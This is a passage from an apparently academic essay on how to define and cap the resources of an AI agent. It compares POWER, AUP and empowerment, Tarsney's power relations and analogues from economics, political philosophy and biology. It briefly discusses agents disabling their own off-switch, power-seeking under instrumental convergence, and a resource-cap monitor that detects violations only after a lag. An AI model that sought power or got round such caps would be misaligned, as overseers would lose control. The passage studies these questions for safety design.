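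The key on the hook is a problem for AUP too. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still take the key on the next, so the penalty for taking it now is small. Turner and colleagues recognise a version of this problem in which an agent disables its own off-switch. Their remedy is to compare the results after several further steps of doing nothing, by which time the agent that left the switch alone has shut down. This works for the off-switch because waiting removes the chance to disable it, but the remedy doesn't help with the key, which will still be there.

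### Influence without goals

POWER and AUP both need a set of goals, but an older measure, empowerment, does not. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv begin their 2005 paper *Empowerment* with the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status and the money in a person's bank account. In their view, having more of any of these means having more options. In a later introduction to the subject, also titled *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

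The agent performs a sequence of *n* actions and then reads its sensors. If the reading reveals a lot about which actions the agent took, the actions had a lot of influence on what it observed. *Mutual information*, written *I*, measures how much one variable reveals about another, in bits. Empowerment is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions can produce:

𝔈ₙ = max *I*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ; *S*),

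where *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ are the actions and *S* is the sensor reading afterwards. Engineers use the same formula for the capacity of a communication channel. Here the sender is the agent's actions and the receiver is its own sensors.

When each action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can produce. Klyubin and colleagues first illustrated this with an agent in a maze, as Salge and colleagues recount. The agent senses its location and can stay where it is or move in four directions. In an open area it can reach five squares in one step, counting the one it is on, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. At the end of a corridor it can only stay or go back, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

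Under this approach, a resource is anything that lets an agent produce a wider range of observations. Klyubin and colleagues consider a creature that lives in complete darkness but can produce a flash and see it. The flash adds to the creature's empowerment whether or not it is useful. Effects an agent never observes add nothing to its empowerment, even if someone cares about them.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a sharper example. A robot can give a person one of two interfaces for three steps. The first is a board of seven switches that don't affect any of the person's four possible goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories and the empowerment is 9 bits. The second lets the person achieve any one of the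 four goals at any of the three steps, or none of them, which makes 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches, and the person would be unable to achieve any of the goals.

Empowerment still depends on a judgement about what matters, because somebody has to choose the sensor. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a sensor that picks out the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. The switchboard would count as worthless under a sensor that recorded only which goal the person had achieved, but choosing that sensor requires the list of goals that empowerment was meant to avoid.

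Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment may never settle on a long-run value. In one of their examples, it depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. Their paper *Conservative Agency* criticises empowerment for depending on how the actions are encoded. A robot that moves one metre per action can get further in five actions than the same robot moving ten centimetres per action. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure influence over the whole history instead of the last observation, which deals with some of the difficulties but not the switchboard problem.

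### Where the three measures disagree

The table assumes that marginal usefulness and AUP use the same goals, that none of those goals involves the lamp, and that the two archives are equally large and, on average, equally useful.

| Change in what the agent has | Marginal usefulness | AUP penalty | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gains a login that helps with several goals | positive | positive | rises |
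| It gains a lamp that helps with no goal | zero | zero | rises |
| It exchanges one archive key for another | zero | positive | unchanged |
| It loses a useful login | negative | positive | falls |
| It gains a useful way to make payments whose effects it can't observe | positive | positive | unchanged |

Marginal usefulness comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "resource", since it separates gains from losses and doesn't count the lamp as a resource. But it excludes the lamp only because of the assumption about goals. If every state gets its own independent random reward, "lamp on" and "lamp off" are different states with different rewards, and the lamp becomes a resource. The same goes for the million folders. Averaging over goals improves on counting outcomes only if the goal distribution treats trivially different outcomes alike.

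Goal-based measures and empowerment often disagree, even when no outcome is trivial. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments in which any outcome could be a person's goal. They ranked the 50 states in each environment by empowerment and by a score that rises with the person's ability to achieve those possible goals. The two rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean they were identical.

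### The same permission in two situations

A simple case shows how much marginal usefulness depends on what the agent already has. Suppose the agent makes one choice among *k* outcomes, and the utility of each outcome is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The best of the *k* outcomes is below some number *x* only if all of them are, which has probability *x*ᵏ. The average of the best is therefore

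∫₀¹ (1 − *x*ᵏ) d*x* = 1 − 1/(*k* + 1) = *k*/(*k* + 1).

Turner's dissertation shows that this is also the POWER of an agent that can move to any of *k* states, in the limit as γ goes to 0.

Now give the agent a permission that adds two outcomes. If it had two already, the average rises from 2/3 to 4/5, a gain of about 0.133. If it had nine, the average rises from 9/10 to 11/12, a gain of about 0.017. The permission is eight times as useful to the first agent, although it opens up the same number of outcomes for both. All three measures show the decline, but to different degrees:

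| Effect of the permission | From 2 outcomes to 4 | From 9 outcomes to 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal usefulness | 0.133 | 0.017 |
| AUP penalty after scaling, with λ = 1 | 0.200 | 0.019 |
| Gain in empowerment | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |

An item's usefulness therefore depends on the situation. For example, we can't say how useful a permission is without knowing what else the agent has.

An additional unit of an item can be more useful than the one before it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a world of yes-or-no features, each controlled by someone who flips a coin unless the agent pays them one unit to choose a particular way. A goal that requires *k* features to be a certain way succeeds with probability 2^(*m* − *k*) if the agent has *m* units, or with certainty once *m* reaches *k*. For a goal that needs three features, the first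 unit adds 0.125 to the probability of success, the second 0.25 and the third 0.5. For a goal that needs only one, the first unit adds 0.5 and the others add nothing. If the two goals have equal weight, the average gains are 0.3125, 0.125 and 0.25, so the third unit is worth twice as much as the second.

An item's usefulness can also depend on what else the agent has. Suppose an account needs both a password and a code from a particular phone. Either one alone adds nothing, but whichever the agent gets second may add a great deal, so an item that scores zero today can become a valuable resource later without changing. This doesn't happen with options. If a new option isn't the best choice for any goal on a short menu, adding more options won't make it the best for any goal, a condition that *Closure operators* calls ordinal submodularity. The password is only part of what the agent needs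 to have the option of using the account.

Current AI systems show the same dependence. In *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026), Lyu, Huang and colleagues found that extra computation helps a stuck coding agent much less if it is already a capable model. They took 194 failed attempts at small programming problems and gave six language models every combination of three kinds of help: an extra round of planning, a specification of what the program should do, and the results of some tests. Each model then revised the program once, and the researchers measured the share of hidden tests the revised program passed. The extra planning raised this share by 0.131 at the weaker end of the range of models and by only 0.007 at the stronger end. The specification raised it by between 0.06 and 0.14 across the whole range.

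The experiments also included 126 failures in larger software projects. Telling a model where to change the code was worth nothing by itself, and telling it what the change should achieve was worth about half as much as telling it both. The experiments cover only one goal, repairing a program, and they measure what the models did instead of the best the models could have done. Even so, they are good evidence that the value of computing power depends on which model gets it.

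Lyu and colleagues summarise each kind of help by its Banzhaf value, a measure from game theory that averages an item's contribution over every combination of the other items. Each item has four contributions to average when there are three items, and would have 524,288 when there are twenty. Adding a twenty-first item could also change the average.

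## Which goals should count, and does the answer rank every situation?

An item's average usefulness depends on what else the agent has and on which goals go into the average. In the library login example, changing the weights on two goals was enough to change whether a cap permitted the login.

Tarsney tries to compare situations without choosing the weights. He assumes only what follows from knowing nothing about an agent's final goals, then looks at which situations still give an agent more power than others.

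### Drawing a goal at random

In this framework, a decision tree represents the agent's situation. At some points in the tree the agent chooses a branch, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes. A policy for the whole tree gives each outcome a definite probability, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a *lottery*.

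A tree therefore offers the agent a set of lotteries, one for each policy, and the agent's attainable utility comes from the best of them. Two trees that offer the same lotteries are equally good for every agent, even if their structures differ. The agent can also randomise between policies, so any mixture of two available lotteries is available too.

Suppose the organisers of a conference choose its location by drawing from a hat that contains one ticket each for Lisbon, Oslo and Prague. An agent with no influence over the draw has only one lottery available, which gives each city a probability of 1/3. An agent that can name the city can choose any lottery over the three.

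Tarsney then imagines drawing the agent's utility function at random, and puts three conditions on the goal distribution. It must be *symmetric*, which means that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change a utility function's probability. For example, an agent that loves Oslo and is lukewarm about the other two cities is as likely as one that loves Prague and is lukewarm about the others. It must be *regular*, which means that every range of utility functions, however small, has some chance of containing the agent's. And it must be *almost surely non-uniform*, which means that the agent has zero probability of valuing all outcomes equally, because such a system has in effect no goals.

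The conditions deliberately don't require each reward to be drawn independently or uniformly. Turner and colleagues assumed both in their worked examples, with rewards between 0 and 1, but not knowing an agent's goals doesn't justify either assumption.

Even with these conditions, the framework assigns utilities only to final outcomes, so it leaves out any preference the agent has about its own conduct, such as a strong aversion to gaining power. Tarsney suggests that someone who knows nothing about the agent should think an aversion to power no more likely than an attraction to it. In that case agents would still tend to choose power, but nobody could be certain that a given agent would. Symmetry also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes, so a useless lamp can count as a resource here too.

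### Four senses of having more power

Roughly, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney gives four exact definitions of "wider" and proves a proposition about each. The table compares two positions, *s* and *t*. A *random agent* is an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function is drawn from any distribution that meets the three conditions, and which tosses a coin between equally good options.

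| Relation | *s* gives more power than *t* if | A random agent offered both |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | *s* offers every lottery that *t* offers, and others | is more likely to choose *s* |
| Interiority | every lottery that *t* offers is strictly inside the range that *s* offers | almost certainly chooses *s* |
| Permuted inclusion | *s* meets the inclusion test after some relabelling of the outcomes in *t* | is at least as likely to choose *s* |
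| Permuted interiority | *s* meets the interiority test after some relabelling of the outcomes in *t* | is more likely to choose *s* |

An agent that may add a second Lisbon ticket to the hat has more power by inclusion, because it can still leave the draw alone but can also raise Lisbon's chance to 1/2. The permission makes no agent worse off. It benefits an agent that likes Lisbon best, but an agent that likes Lisbon least gains nothing and will be indifferent to it.

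A veto over one city gives more power by interiority, because the agent can move a little probability from any city to any other. Every agent with a preference can therefore improve on the plain draw, and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get the better position. Power of this kind is the closest the framework comes to an all-purpose resource. Tarsney's examples are money, energy and computing power, though calling them useful for every goal is an idealisation.

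Survival also fits these relations. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent can usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing. The proofs are short, and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has complained that such results are too trivial to be interesting.

Few real choices meet either test, because most involve trade-offs. The two permuted relations cover more cases because they don't depend on which particular outcomes an agent can influence. Under these relations, permission to add a Lisbon ticket gives the same power as permission to add an Oslo ticket.

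The result is weaker because an option that gives more power by permuted inclusion is not always more likely to be chosen. In Tarsney's example, going up gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes. Going down lets the agent choose between 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6, 2/3, 1/6. Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns the lottery for going up into the first lottery for going down, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. But a random agent is equally likely to go either way. It goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second, and the extra lottery only helps agents that would have gone down anyway.

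With permuted interiority, agents again tend to favor the more powerful position, but not always. For example, an agent that cares only about Lisbon will choose a narrow range of lotteries over a wide one if the narrow range makes Lisbon more likely.

### A veto or two extra tickets

All four relations leave many pairs of situations unranked. Tarsney's fifth proposition is that some gaps are unavoidable, because no complete ranking of situations agrees with the choices of random agents on every admissible goal distribution. Three outcomes are enough to prove it.

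The agent can have one of two items before the draw. The first is the veto, which removes one city and leaves the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. The second is two extra tickets for any one city, which raise that city's chance to 3/5 and leave the others at 1/5 each. An agent that is easy to please has utility 1 for two of the cities and 0 for the third, while an agent that is hard to please has utility 1 for one city and 0 for the other two.

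| Attainable utility | Neither item | Veto | Two tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 2/3 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The easy-to-please agent wants the veto, because it can remove the only city it dislikes. The hard-to-please agent wants the tickets.

To finish the proof, we need two goal distributions that meet the three conditions. In the first, the agent is easy to please with probability 99%, and each city is equally likely to be the one it dislikes. Otherwise, its three utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. This distribution is symmetric, regular and almost surely non-uniform, and an agent drawn from it chooses the veto with probability at least 99%. The second distribution replaces "easy to please" with "hard to please". It meets the same conditions, and an agent drawn from it chooses the tickets with probability at least 99%.

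A complete ranking has to place the veto above the tickets, below them or level with them. The first distribution rules out "below" and the second rules out "above". Each also rules out "level", which would require agents to be equally likely to choose either item on every distribution.

The disagreement can grow with the number of outcomes. With 100 cities, the veto raises a hard-to-please agent's chance of getting its favourite from 1/100 to 1/99, while the extra tickets raise it to 3/102, or 1/34.

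In the three-city case, which item is better depends only on *m*, the utility of the agent's second-favourite city when its favourite has utility 1 and its least favourite 0. The veto is worth (1 + *m*)/2 and the tickets are worth 3/5 + *m*/5, so the veto is better whenever *m* is above 1/3. Swapping utilities between cities never changes *m*, so the symmetry condition can't determine which item is better.

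Counting rearrangements of the rewards, as Turner and colleagues do, can't settle whether the veto or the tickets are more useful either. Under every rearrangement, the veto is more useful if the agent is easy to please, and the tickets are more useful if it is hard to please.

Some measures do rank every situation. Tarsney considers one that takes the highest probability the agent can give to each set of outcomes, then averages these probabilities over all the sets. This measure ranks the veto (0.6875) above the tickets (0.65), even for a population of agents that would nearly all choose the tickets.

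Average attainable utility also ranks everything once someone has chosen a goal distribution. These are the gains from each item over the plain draw:

| Goal distribution | Marginal usefulness of the veto | Marginal usefulness of the tickets |
|---|---|---|
| All agents easy to please | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| All agents hard to please | 0.167 | 0.267 |
| Independent uniform utilities | 0.125 | 0.100 |

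A cap of 0.2 on the gain from any one item would forbid only the veto in the first row, only the tickets in the second and nothing in the third. But every number in the table is positive, because the plain draw is strictly inside the range of lotteries that each item offers, so every agent with a preference gains from either item. In this example, then, nobody has to choose a goal distribution to show that both items are resources. The choice matters only for deciding which resource is larger, which is necessary for applying a cap.

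Tarsney concludes that predicting an agent's choice in cases like this can require fairly substantive information about how it came to have its utility function. Thorstad likewise wants assumptions about an agent's training and capacity to learn before drawing conclusions about its behaviour from what most value functions favour. The need for such information reduces the appeal of a cap that works whatever the agent wants. The cap keeps some appeal because a developer might learn that a training method tends to produce agents that care intensely about a few outcomes without learning which outcomes those are. In the conference example, knowing that much would be enough to rank the tickets above the veto.

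### Power relative to an observer

If the ranking depends on a goal distribution, it matters whose distribution it is. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) argue that writers on AI risk use "power" in three senses, only one of which involves uncertainty about goals.

*Resource control power* is the ability to allocate or withhold things valuable to humanity, including other people's labour and decisions. The president of the United States has a lot of it. An agent that controlled one of Jupiter's moons would gain little of this power, even if the moon were crucial to its plans, because people don't depend on that moon as they do on iron.

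*Goal robust power* is being well placed to achieve one particular goal whatever happens. If two people take the bus to the airport and only one has money for a taxi, that person has more of this power because they can still get there if the bus breaks down. What counts as a resource depends on the goal and the agent's abilities. Money is not much help to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk, and a car is a much more reliable way to get to work for someone who can drive than for someone who can't.

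*Goal agnostic power* is the sense closest to POWER and to a functional definition of resources. An agent has it if an observer who doesn't know the agent's goals would consider the agent likely to achieve them. Levinstein and Rushing stress that it therefore depends on the observer's beliefs about the agent's goals and about which means the agent would expect to work.

A position can rank very differently on resource control and on usefulness across goals. The presidency ranks at or near the top for resource control, but it would get in the way of someone who wanted to play professional baseball or avoid the press. Most people would probably take an easy $10 million, while many would avoid becoming president. An observer who expects ambitious agents will therefore give the presidency a higher goal-agnostic score than one who expects agents who want a quiet life.

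Levinstein and Rushing regard goal agnostic power as a tool for forecasting and for planning safeguards, not as something dangerous in itself, since an AI system has no reason to care about an observer's prior beliefs. It still seems reasonable to base a cap on this quantity, since speed limits also depend on what regulators believe about drivers they have never met. But two honest auditors who agree on everything an agent can do could still disagree about whether it is over its limit, if they assume different probability distributions over its goals. A rule would therefore have to specify the goal distribution as well as the limit.

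Another option, based on resource control power, is to use human goals. A cap based on those goals would protect what people need, whatever the agent wants. It would miss things that matter only to the agent, such as the moon, until the agent found a way to use them to get something people need.

### Counting options

Economists ran into the same difficulty when they tried to measure freedom of choice by asking which *menu*, or set of options, gives a person more freedom. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that the only way to rank menus that satisfies three plausible-looking axioms is to count the options, a principle they call "naive".

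*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, by the economist James Foster (2010), sets out the axioms and a short proof. First, all menus with a single option offer equal freedom. Second, a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone. Third, adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared one from both, doesn't change how they rank.

The menus {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} show how counting follows. The first axiom makes {*a*} and {*c*} equal, so adding *b* to both makes {*a*, *b*} equal to {*c*, *b*}. It also makes {*b*} and {*d*} equal, so adding *c* to both makes {*c*, *b*} equal to {*c*, *d*}. The two original menus are therefore equal. Repeating this for larger menus shows that any two menus of the same size are equal, and the second axiom then ranks larger menus above smaller ones.

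Foster traces the result to the first axiom. Even if we weaken the other two until hardly anyone could object to them, the only rankings left are counting options, counting them up to some maximum, and treating all menus as equal. The first axiom is also the least believable of the three for an AI agent, because it treats a menu containing only a login to an empty folder as equal to one containing only a login to a bank.

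Yet a similar assumption is easy to make by accident. With independent uniform utilities, POWER ranks one-off choices by the number of outcomes too.

The cautious alternative is to rank one menu above another in freedom only if it contains everything in the other and something else. This is the economists' version of Tarsney's inclusion relation. Foster describes the two methods as a choice between "severe incompleteness" and "profound arbitrariness", and looks for something in between.

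One such method ranks menu *A* at least as high as menu *B* if, for every preference in a limited set of possible preferences, the best option in *A* is at least as good as the best option in *B*. The method ranks every pair of menus when the set has only one preference, but when the set includes every preference, *A* ranks at least as high as *B* only if it contains every option in *B*.

Goals that rank individual options in opposite orders can still rank some sets of options the same way. Foster's example is Kamala, a film fan who on some nights wants dancing and no fights, and on other nights the opposite. Her two preferences rank four films in opposite orders, so no film is better than another under both. But under both preferences, a menu with the best film for a dance night and the best for a fight night outranks a menu with the two middle films, because the first menu has her favourite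 in either mood. Similarly, two specialised tools may be a larger resource than two mediocre ones for every goal under consideration, even if the goals rank the individual tools differently.

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that a usable concept of freedom had to rank every situation. His measure gives each preference a probability and averages the utility of the best option, much as POWER does. Suppose the dance-night film is worth 5 to Kamala on a dance night and −5 on a fight night, while the fight-night film is worth −3 on a dance night and 3 on a fight night. If both moods are equally likely, each film alone averages 0, so they rank equally. If dance nights have a probability of 0.6, the averages are 1 and −0.6. At 0.4 they are −1 and 0.6, so the order reverses.

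Foster shows that Arrow's ranking of two menus holds for every choice of probabilities exactly when all the preferences agree, and suggests testing the ranking against a limited set of probabilities. Someone capping an AI agent could similarly list the goal distributions that seem credible and trust only the comparisons that hold for all of them. The longer the list, the fewer comparisons will hold. I think this is the most sensible of these methods, although someone still has to decide which distributions are credible.

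### Goods that everyone is presumed to want

Another precedent comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls needed to compare how well off people are without judging what they want from life, so he used *primary goods*, which he defined as "things that every rational man is presumed to want". His examples include rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. This is very close to defining resources by their usefulness to agents with unknown goals, then listing them.

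Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, objects that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. Their needs vary with health, climate, location, working conditions, temperament and body size, which affects how much food and clothing they require. Someone with a disability may get much less out of a given income than someone without one, but Rawls's principle gives that person no extra income for this reason. Rawls replied that such hard cases can distract our moral judgement. But Sen thinks the differences are widespread, and that judging advantage by primary goods alone is therefore "partially blind".

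Sen thinks the underlying mistake is to treat advantage as something contained in goods, when it is a relationship between goods and a person. He calls this a kind of fetishism. *Freer than others*, a review in the London Review of Books, replies that the criticism fits money better than it fits liberty, which is on Rawls's list and is hardly just a means to freedom.

The objection applies almost unchanged to AI agents. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, an extra round of planning helped weak coding models far more than strong ones, which is a case of unequal conversion. A resource list with a single set of limits ignores that two agents with equal budgets, and even identical goals, may differ greatly in what they can achieve.

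Marginal usefulness takes this into account, provided that it covers only the policies each agent can find. But a thousand dollars is then a different quantity of resource for each agent that might receive it, so a regulator who wanted to apply the same cap to a hundred agents would need a hundred assessments. Rawls's index misses some of the differences between agents, but it is much easier to use, which is an advantage in a public rule.

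### Near-total power

The ranking is most reliable at the top. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that can name the conference city gets its favourite, whichever that is. No agent, whether easy or hard to please, prefers the veto or the tickets, so the ranking here holds for any distribution of goals.

Having slightly less than absolute power is nearly as good. Suppose an agent can give any outcome a probability of at least 1 − δ. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, its attainable utility is at least (1 − δ) times the utility of its favourite outcome, so it loses at most δ compared with absolute power. Any other position can therefore beat this one by at most δ for any goal, and so by at most δ on average over any distribution of goals.

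If δ = 0.01, an easy-to-please agent could still prefer the veto, which guarantees it a utility of 1, but it would gain at most 0.01 by choosing it. A hard-to-please agent would get at least 0.99 instead of the veto's 0.5. For this reason Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be a better guide to the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than to behaviour in a world with many strong competitors, where nobody can get close to such power and trying has serious drawbacks.

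This partly answers the worry about arbitrary weights. People who disagree about an agent's likely goals can still agree that it must not get into a position where it could bring about almost anything. But a cap has to stop the agent well before that, while it is still collecting logins and permissions, and at that stage how situations rank can depend on the goal distribution.

Whether power is absolute also depends on which outcomes are considered. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could get any toppings just by asking. Each has absolute power over the toppings, and nobody is worse off for it. Similarly, the agent that names the conference city has complete control over which of three outcomes occurs, and perhaps very little control over anything else. Near-absolute power is a warning sign only if the outcomes include the things people are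 afraid of losing.

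## Is a definition by usefulness circular?

Under POWER, AUP and Tarsney's relations, an item matters only because of what an agent can do with it. Critics call such definitions circular, which can mean three different things. One complaint is that the definition is trivial. If resources are whatever is useful, then "resources are useful" is true by definition and gives no information about the world. Identifying resources may also be circular, because someone must already know what the agent could do with an item to tell whether it is a resource. Regulation may be circular too, because a cap on whatever increases ability is a cap on ability, which is the bound people hoped to get by capping resources.

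### Useful by definition

Carlsmith's remark that power is useful "almost by definition" invites the objection that the claim is trivial, which Gallow raises in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then more power is worth having. But birthday candles and a talent for dancing the Macarena are also worth having in this sense if getting them means giving nothing up, and nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will have either.

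Power in this sense also depends on the agent's ends. They determine what counts as a sacrifice for the agent and which abilities are effective, so people who don't know the agent's ends don't know what power would look like for it, or whether its gain would be humanity's loss. Thorstad has a similar complaint about Turner and colleagues, who say an agent has more power when it is better placed to achieve its goals. It isn't surprising that agents would seek that kind of power, including agents that want to save the whales or drink green tea.

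Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary but denies that they are tautologies, except perhaps in the sense that every mathematical truth is one. He also points out that his own relations, unlike Gallow's definition, do not concern the ends an agent happens to have. An elementary result can still be informative. Good's theorem, for example, shows that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off, and Tarsney thinks it is worth knowing even though information is almost never free.

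His results also have less obvious consequences for how much risk an agent will run to reach a better position. Suppose that, in the example of the conference whose location is drawn from a hat, an agent can try to get a veto over one city. With probability *p* the attempt fails and the conference goes to the agent's least favourite city. If its favourite city is worth 1, its least favourite 0 and the third *m*, the plain draw is worth (1 + *m*)/3 and the attempt is worth (1 − *p*)(1 + *m*)/2. The attempt is better whenever *p* is below 1/3, whatever *m* is, so every agent with a preference among the cities will accept any risk of its worst result below one in three to get the veto. This follows by algebra from the definitions, but a real agent might refuse the gamble. In that case, either it doesn't maximise expected utility or somebody has described its options wrongly.

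Despite the remark about definitions, Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim. A definition of power isn't enough to tell which things in an environment are useful for many goals. In the hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders had no direct use for a ramp, but they learned to lock the ramps away because the seekers could use them to get past the hiders' defences. Finding this out required running the experiment, or at least thinking about how ramps work. Carlsmith also imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and plans to send electricity only to one town. The system never considers plans that involve gaining influence, so it wouldn't seek influence even if more would be useful to it.

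So "resources are useful" is trivial under this definition, and it isn't evidence about what AI systems will do. But "this login is a resource" is not trivial, because it is false if the employer has closed the account.

To avoid circularity, the definition needs an account of usefulness that doesn't mention resources. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's thesis requires an account of what it is to promote a goal. A functional definition of resources requires one too. Attainable utility provides such an account using policies, outcomes and probabilities, so the definition isn't circular.

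Gallow's candles are still awkward for this definition. A candle helps with a few goals. If a goal distribution includes those goals and the candle hinders none of the others, its marginal usefulness is slightly above zero, so it counts as a resource. It differs from a bank account only in how useful it is, which depends on the weights that somebody gives to the goals.

### The same charge in management

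Management scholars have argued for more than twenty years about whether defining resources by their function makes the resource-based view empty. The resource-based view is a theory of why some firms keep doing better than others in the same industry. According to the theory, these firms control resources that are valuable, rare, and hard to imitate or replace, and they have the organisation to use them.

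The most widely debated definitions come from a 1991 article by Jay Barney, which *The resource-based view* (Kraaijenbrink, Spender and Groen, 2010) quotes and criticises. Barney says a firm's resources include all the assets, capabilities, knowledge and other things under its control that enable it "to conceive of and implement strategies that improve its efficiency and effectiveness". Resources are valuable when they enable a firm to conceive of or implement such strategies. A firm has a competitive advantage when it is carrying out a value-creating strategy that no current or potential competitor is carrying out at the same time. The first two definitions are so similar that something could hardly count as a resource without also counting as valuable.

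Priem and Butler (2001), in *Is the resource-based view a useful perspective for strategic management research?*, objected that the definitions were imprecise and that supporters of the theory had avoided working out what resources are worth. Priem and Butler also argued that the theory was tautological. They took the claim that only valuable and rare resources can be sources of competitive advantage, and replaced its terms with their definitions. No study of firms could disprove the result, which is roughly that a firm that can improve its efficiency in ways its competitors don't must have something that improves efficiency and that few competitors have.

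Barney's reply in the same issue of the journal, *Is the Resource-Based "View" a Useful Perspective for Strategic Management Research?* (2001), argues that one can do this to any theory of strategy. Michael Porter's theory, for instance, is that firms in attractive industries outperform firms in unattractive ones. This becomes empty if an attractive industry is defined as one where firms perform well. Porter avoids the problem by describing attractiveness through five features of an industry, such as rivalry between firms and the threat of new competitors, which a researcher can examine without looking at the firms' performance. Barney adds that every result in game theory follows from its assumptions and the laws of mathematics, yet some of these results are surprising and lead to useful research.

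Barney judged a theory by whether it specifies at least some of its terms well enough to produce claims that a study could contradict. He thought the 1991 article had done this for imitability, by arguing that a resource is costly to copy if a firm got it through unique historical circumstances, and had partly done it for rarity. Value was the least specified of the three. Barney conceded that the theory doesn't determine it, so a researcher has to get it from a separate model of the firm's market. Priem and Butler (2001), in *Tautology in the resource-based view*, repeated the charge of tautology and took up this concession, since both sides now agreed that a resource's value comes from outside the theory.

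Kraaijenbrink and colleagues sorted the criticisms of the resource-based view into eight groups and thought it could withstand five of them, but not the charge of tautology. They concluded that the theory was "unmistakably tautological" because value and uniqueness appeared both in the explanation and in what it was meant to explain. They allowed that it might still serve as a rule of thumb to remind managers to look for things that rivals can't get. But Birger Wernerfelt, whose 1984 paper started the theory, had already suggested in 1995 that the idea was so obvious that people would soon stop mentioning it. People kept mentioning it, and Ketchen and Barney (2021), in *Resource-Based Theory and the Value Creation Framework*, were still addressing the question of tautology two decades after the original exchange.

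The critics seem to be right that defining resources by usefulness makes a theory circular, but the same definition can still work for a cap on an agent's resources. Saying that an agent did well because it had many resources explains nothing if we count its resources by how well it did. Someone who stops an agent from taking a login because it would raise the agent's attainable utility isn't trying to explain anything. They do need to know what the login is worth, though, and the resource-based view doesn't cover how to work that out.

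### Two repairs, tried on a cap

Kraaijenbrink and colleagues discuss two ways to separate the value of a resource from the advantage it explains. The first is to set the value without reference to how well the firm does. For an AI agent, the obvious choice is a price. An hour of server time might count as two dollars' worth of resources, whatever the agent does with it.

This removes the circle, but it brings back the resource list, because only things with a price can be on it. It also undercounts some resources. Kraaijenbrink and colleagues describe a distinction between how useful a customer thinks something is, how much the customer would pay for it, and how much the customer actually pays. An agent that finds its employer's cloud login in a configuration file pays nothing for it, so if the cap counts what the agent paid, the login uses up none of its allowance.

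Engineers could get a better outside value by using a reference agent. They could give the login to a standard model in a copy of the environment and compare how many of a fixed set of tasks it completes with and without the login. This would still measure usefulness, but it wouldn't depend on the capped agent's own record. The value would be less accurate the more the two agents differed, since Lyu and colleagues found that the same help can benefit one model far more than another. If the capped agent is more inventive than the reference agent, it may find a use for something that scored zero in the test.

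The second repair is to add a time lag, so that a firm's current resources explain its later advantage and the two are no longer the same thing. Kraaijenbrink and colleagues aren't enthusiastic, because this turns the resource-based view into a theory in which a firm's past largely determines its future and managers can do little to change it. The theory would then not explain the most interesting cases, in which firms that started out alike end up very different.

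With an AI agent, the lag makes the claim testable. Researchers could record which logins a group of agents held at noon and compare what they achieved by evening. But a cap has to act when the agent acquires something, before the effects are visible. Suppose a cap limits an agent's total gain to 0.2. The agent picks up one login a day, each login adds 0.1, and each effect becomes visible three days later. On day six, the visible effects of the first three logins total 0.3, and the monitor first detects that the agent is over the limit, but the agent already has six logins, worth 0.6.

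The lag also makes the definition depend on what an agent does instead of what it could do. An agent that puts a login aside for a month shows no benefit from it, no matter how much the login would let it do. Experience with one agent can help set a cap for the next, so the lag is of some use for collecting evidence, but it doesn't work as a definition of what to cap.

### Fitness as a disposition

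Biologists have dealt with a very similar charge for much longer. Herbert Spencer summed up natural selection as the survival of the fittest. If the fittest organisms are those that leave the most offspring, the principle reduces to "organisms that leave more offspring leave more offspring." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* recounts that biologists have often made the problem worse by defining fitness this way. C. H. Waddington, for example, wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those most effective in leaving gametes, or reproductive cells, to the next generation.

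Philosophers usually answer by treating fitness as a disposition, a view Mills and Beatty developed in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (1979). Fragility, for example, is a disposition. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and if it does break, its fragility helps explain why, because it comes from the way the glass's molecules hold together. Likewise, an organism can have a strong tendency to leave offspring and still have none because lightning strikes it. Its fitness comes from its physical traits and their relation to its environment, and these exist whether or not it reproduces.

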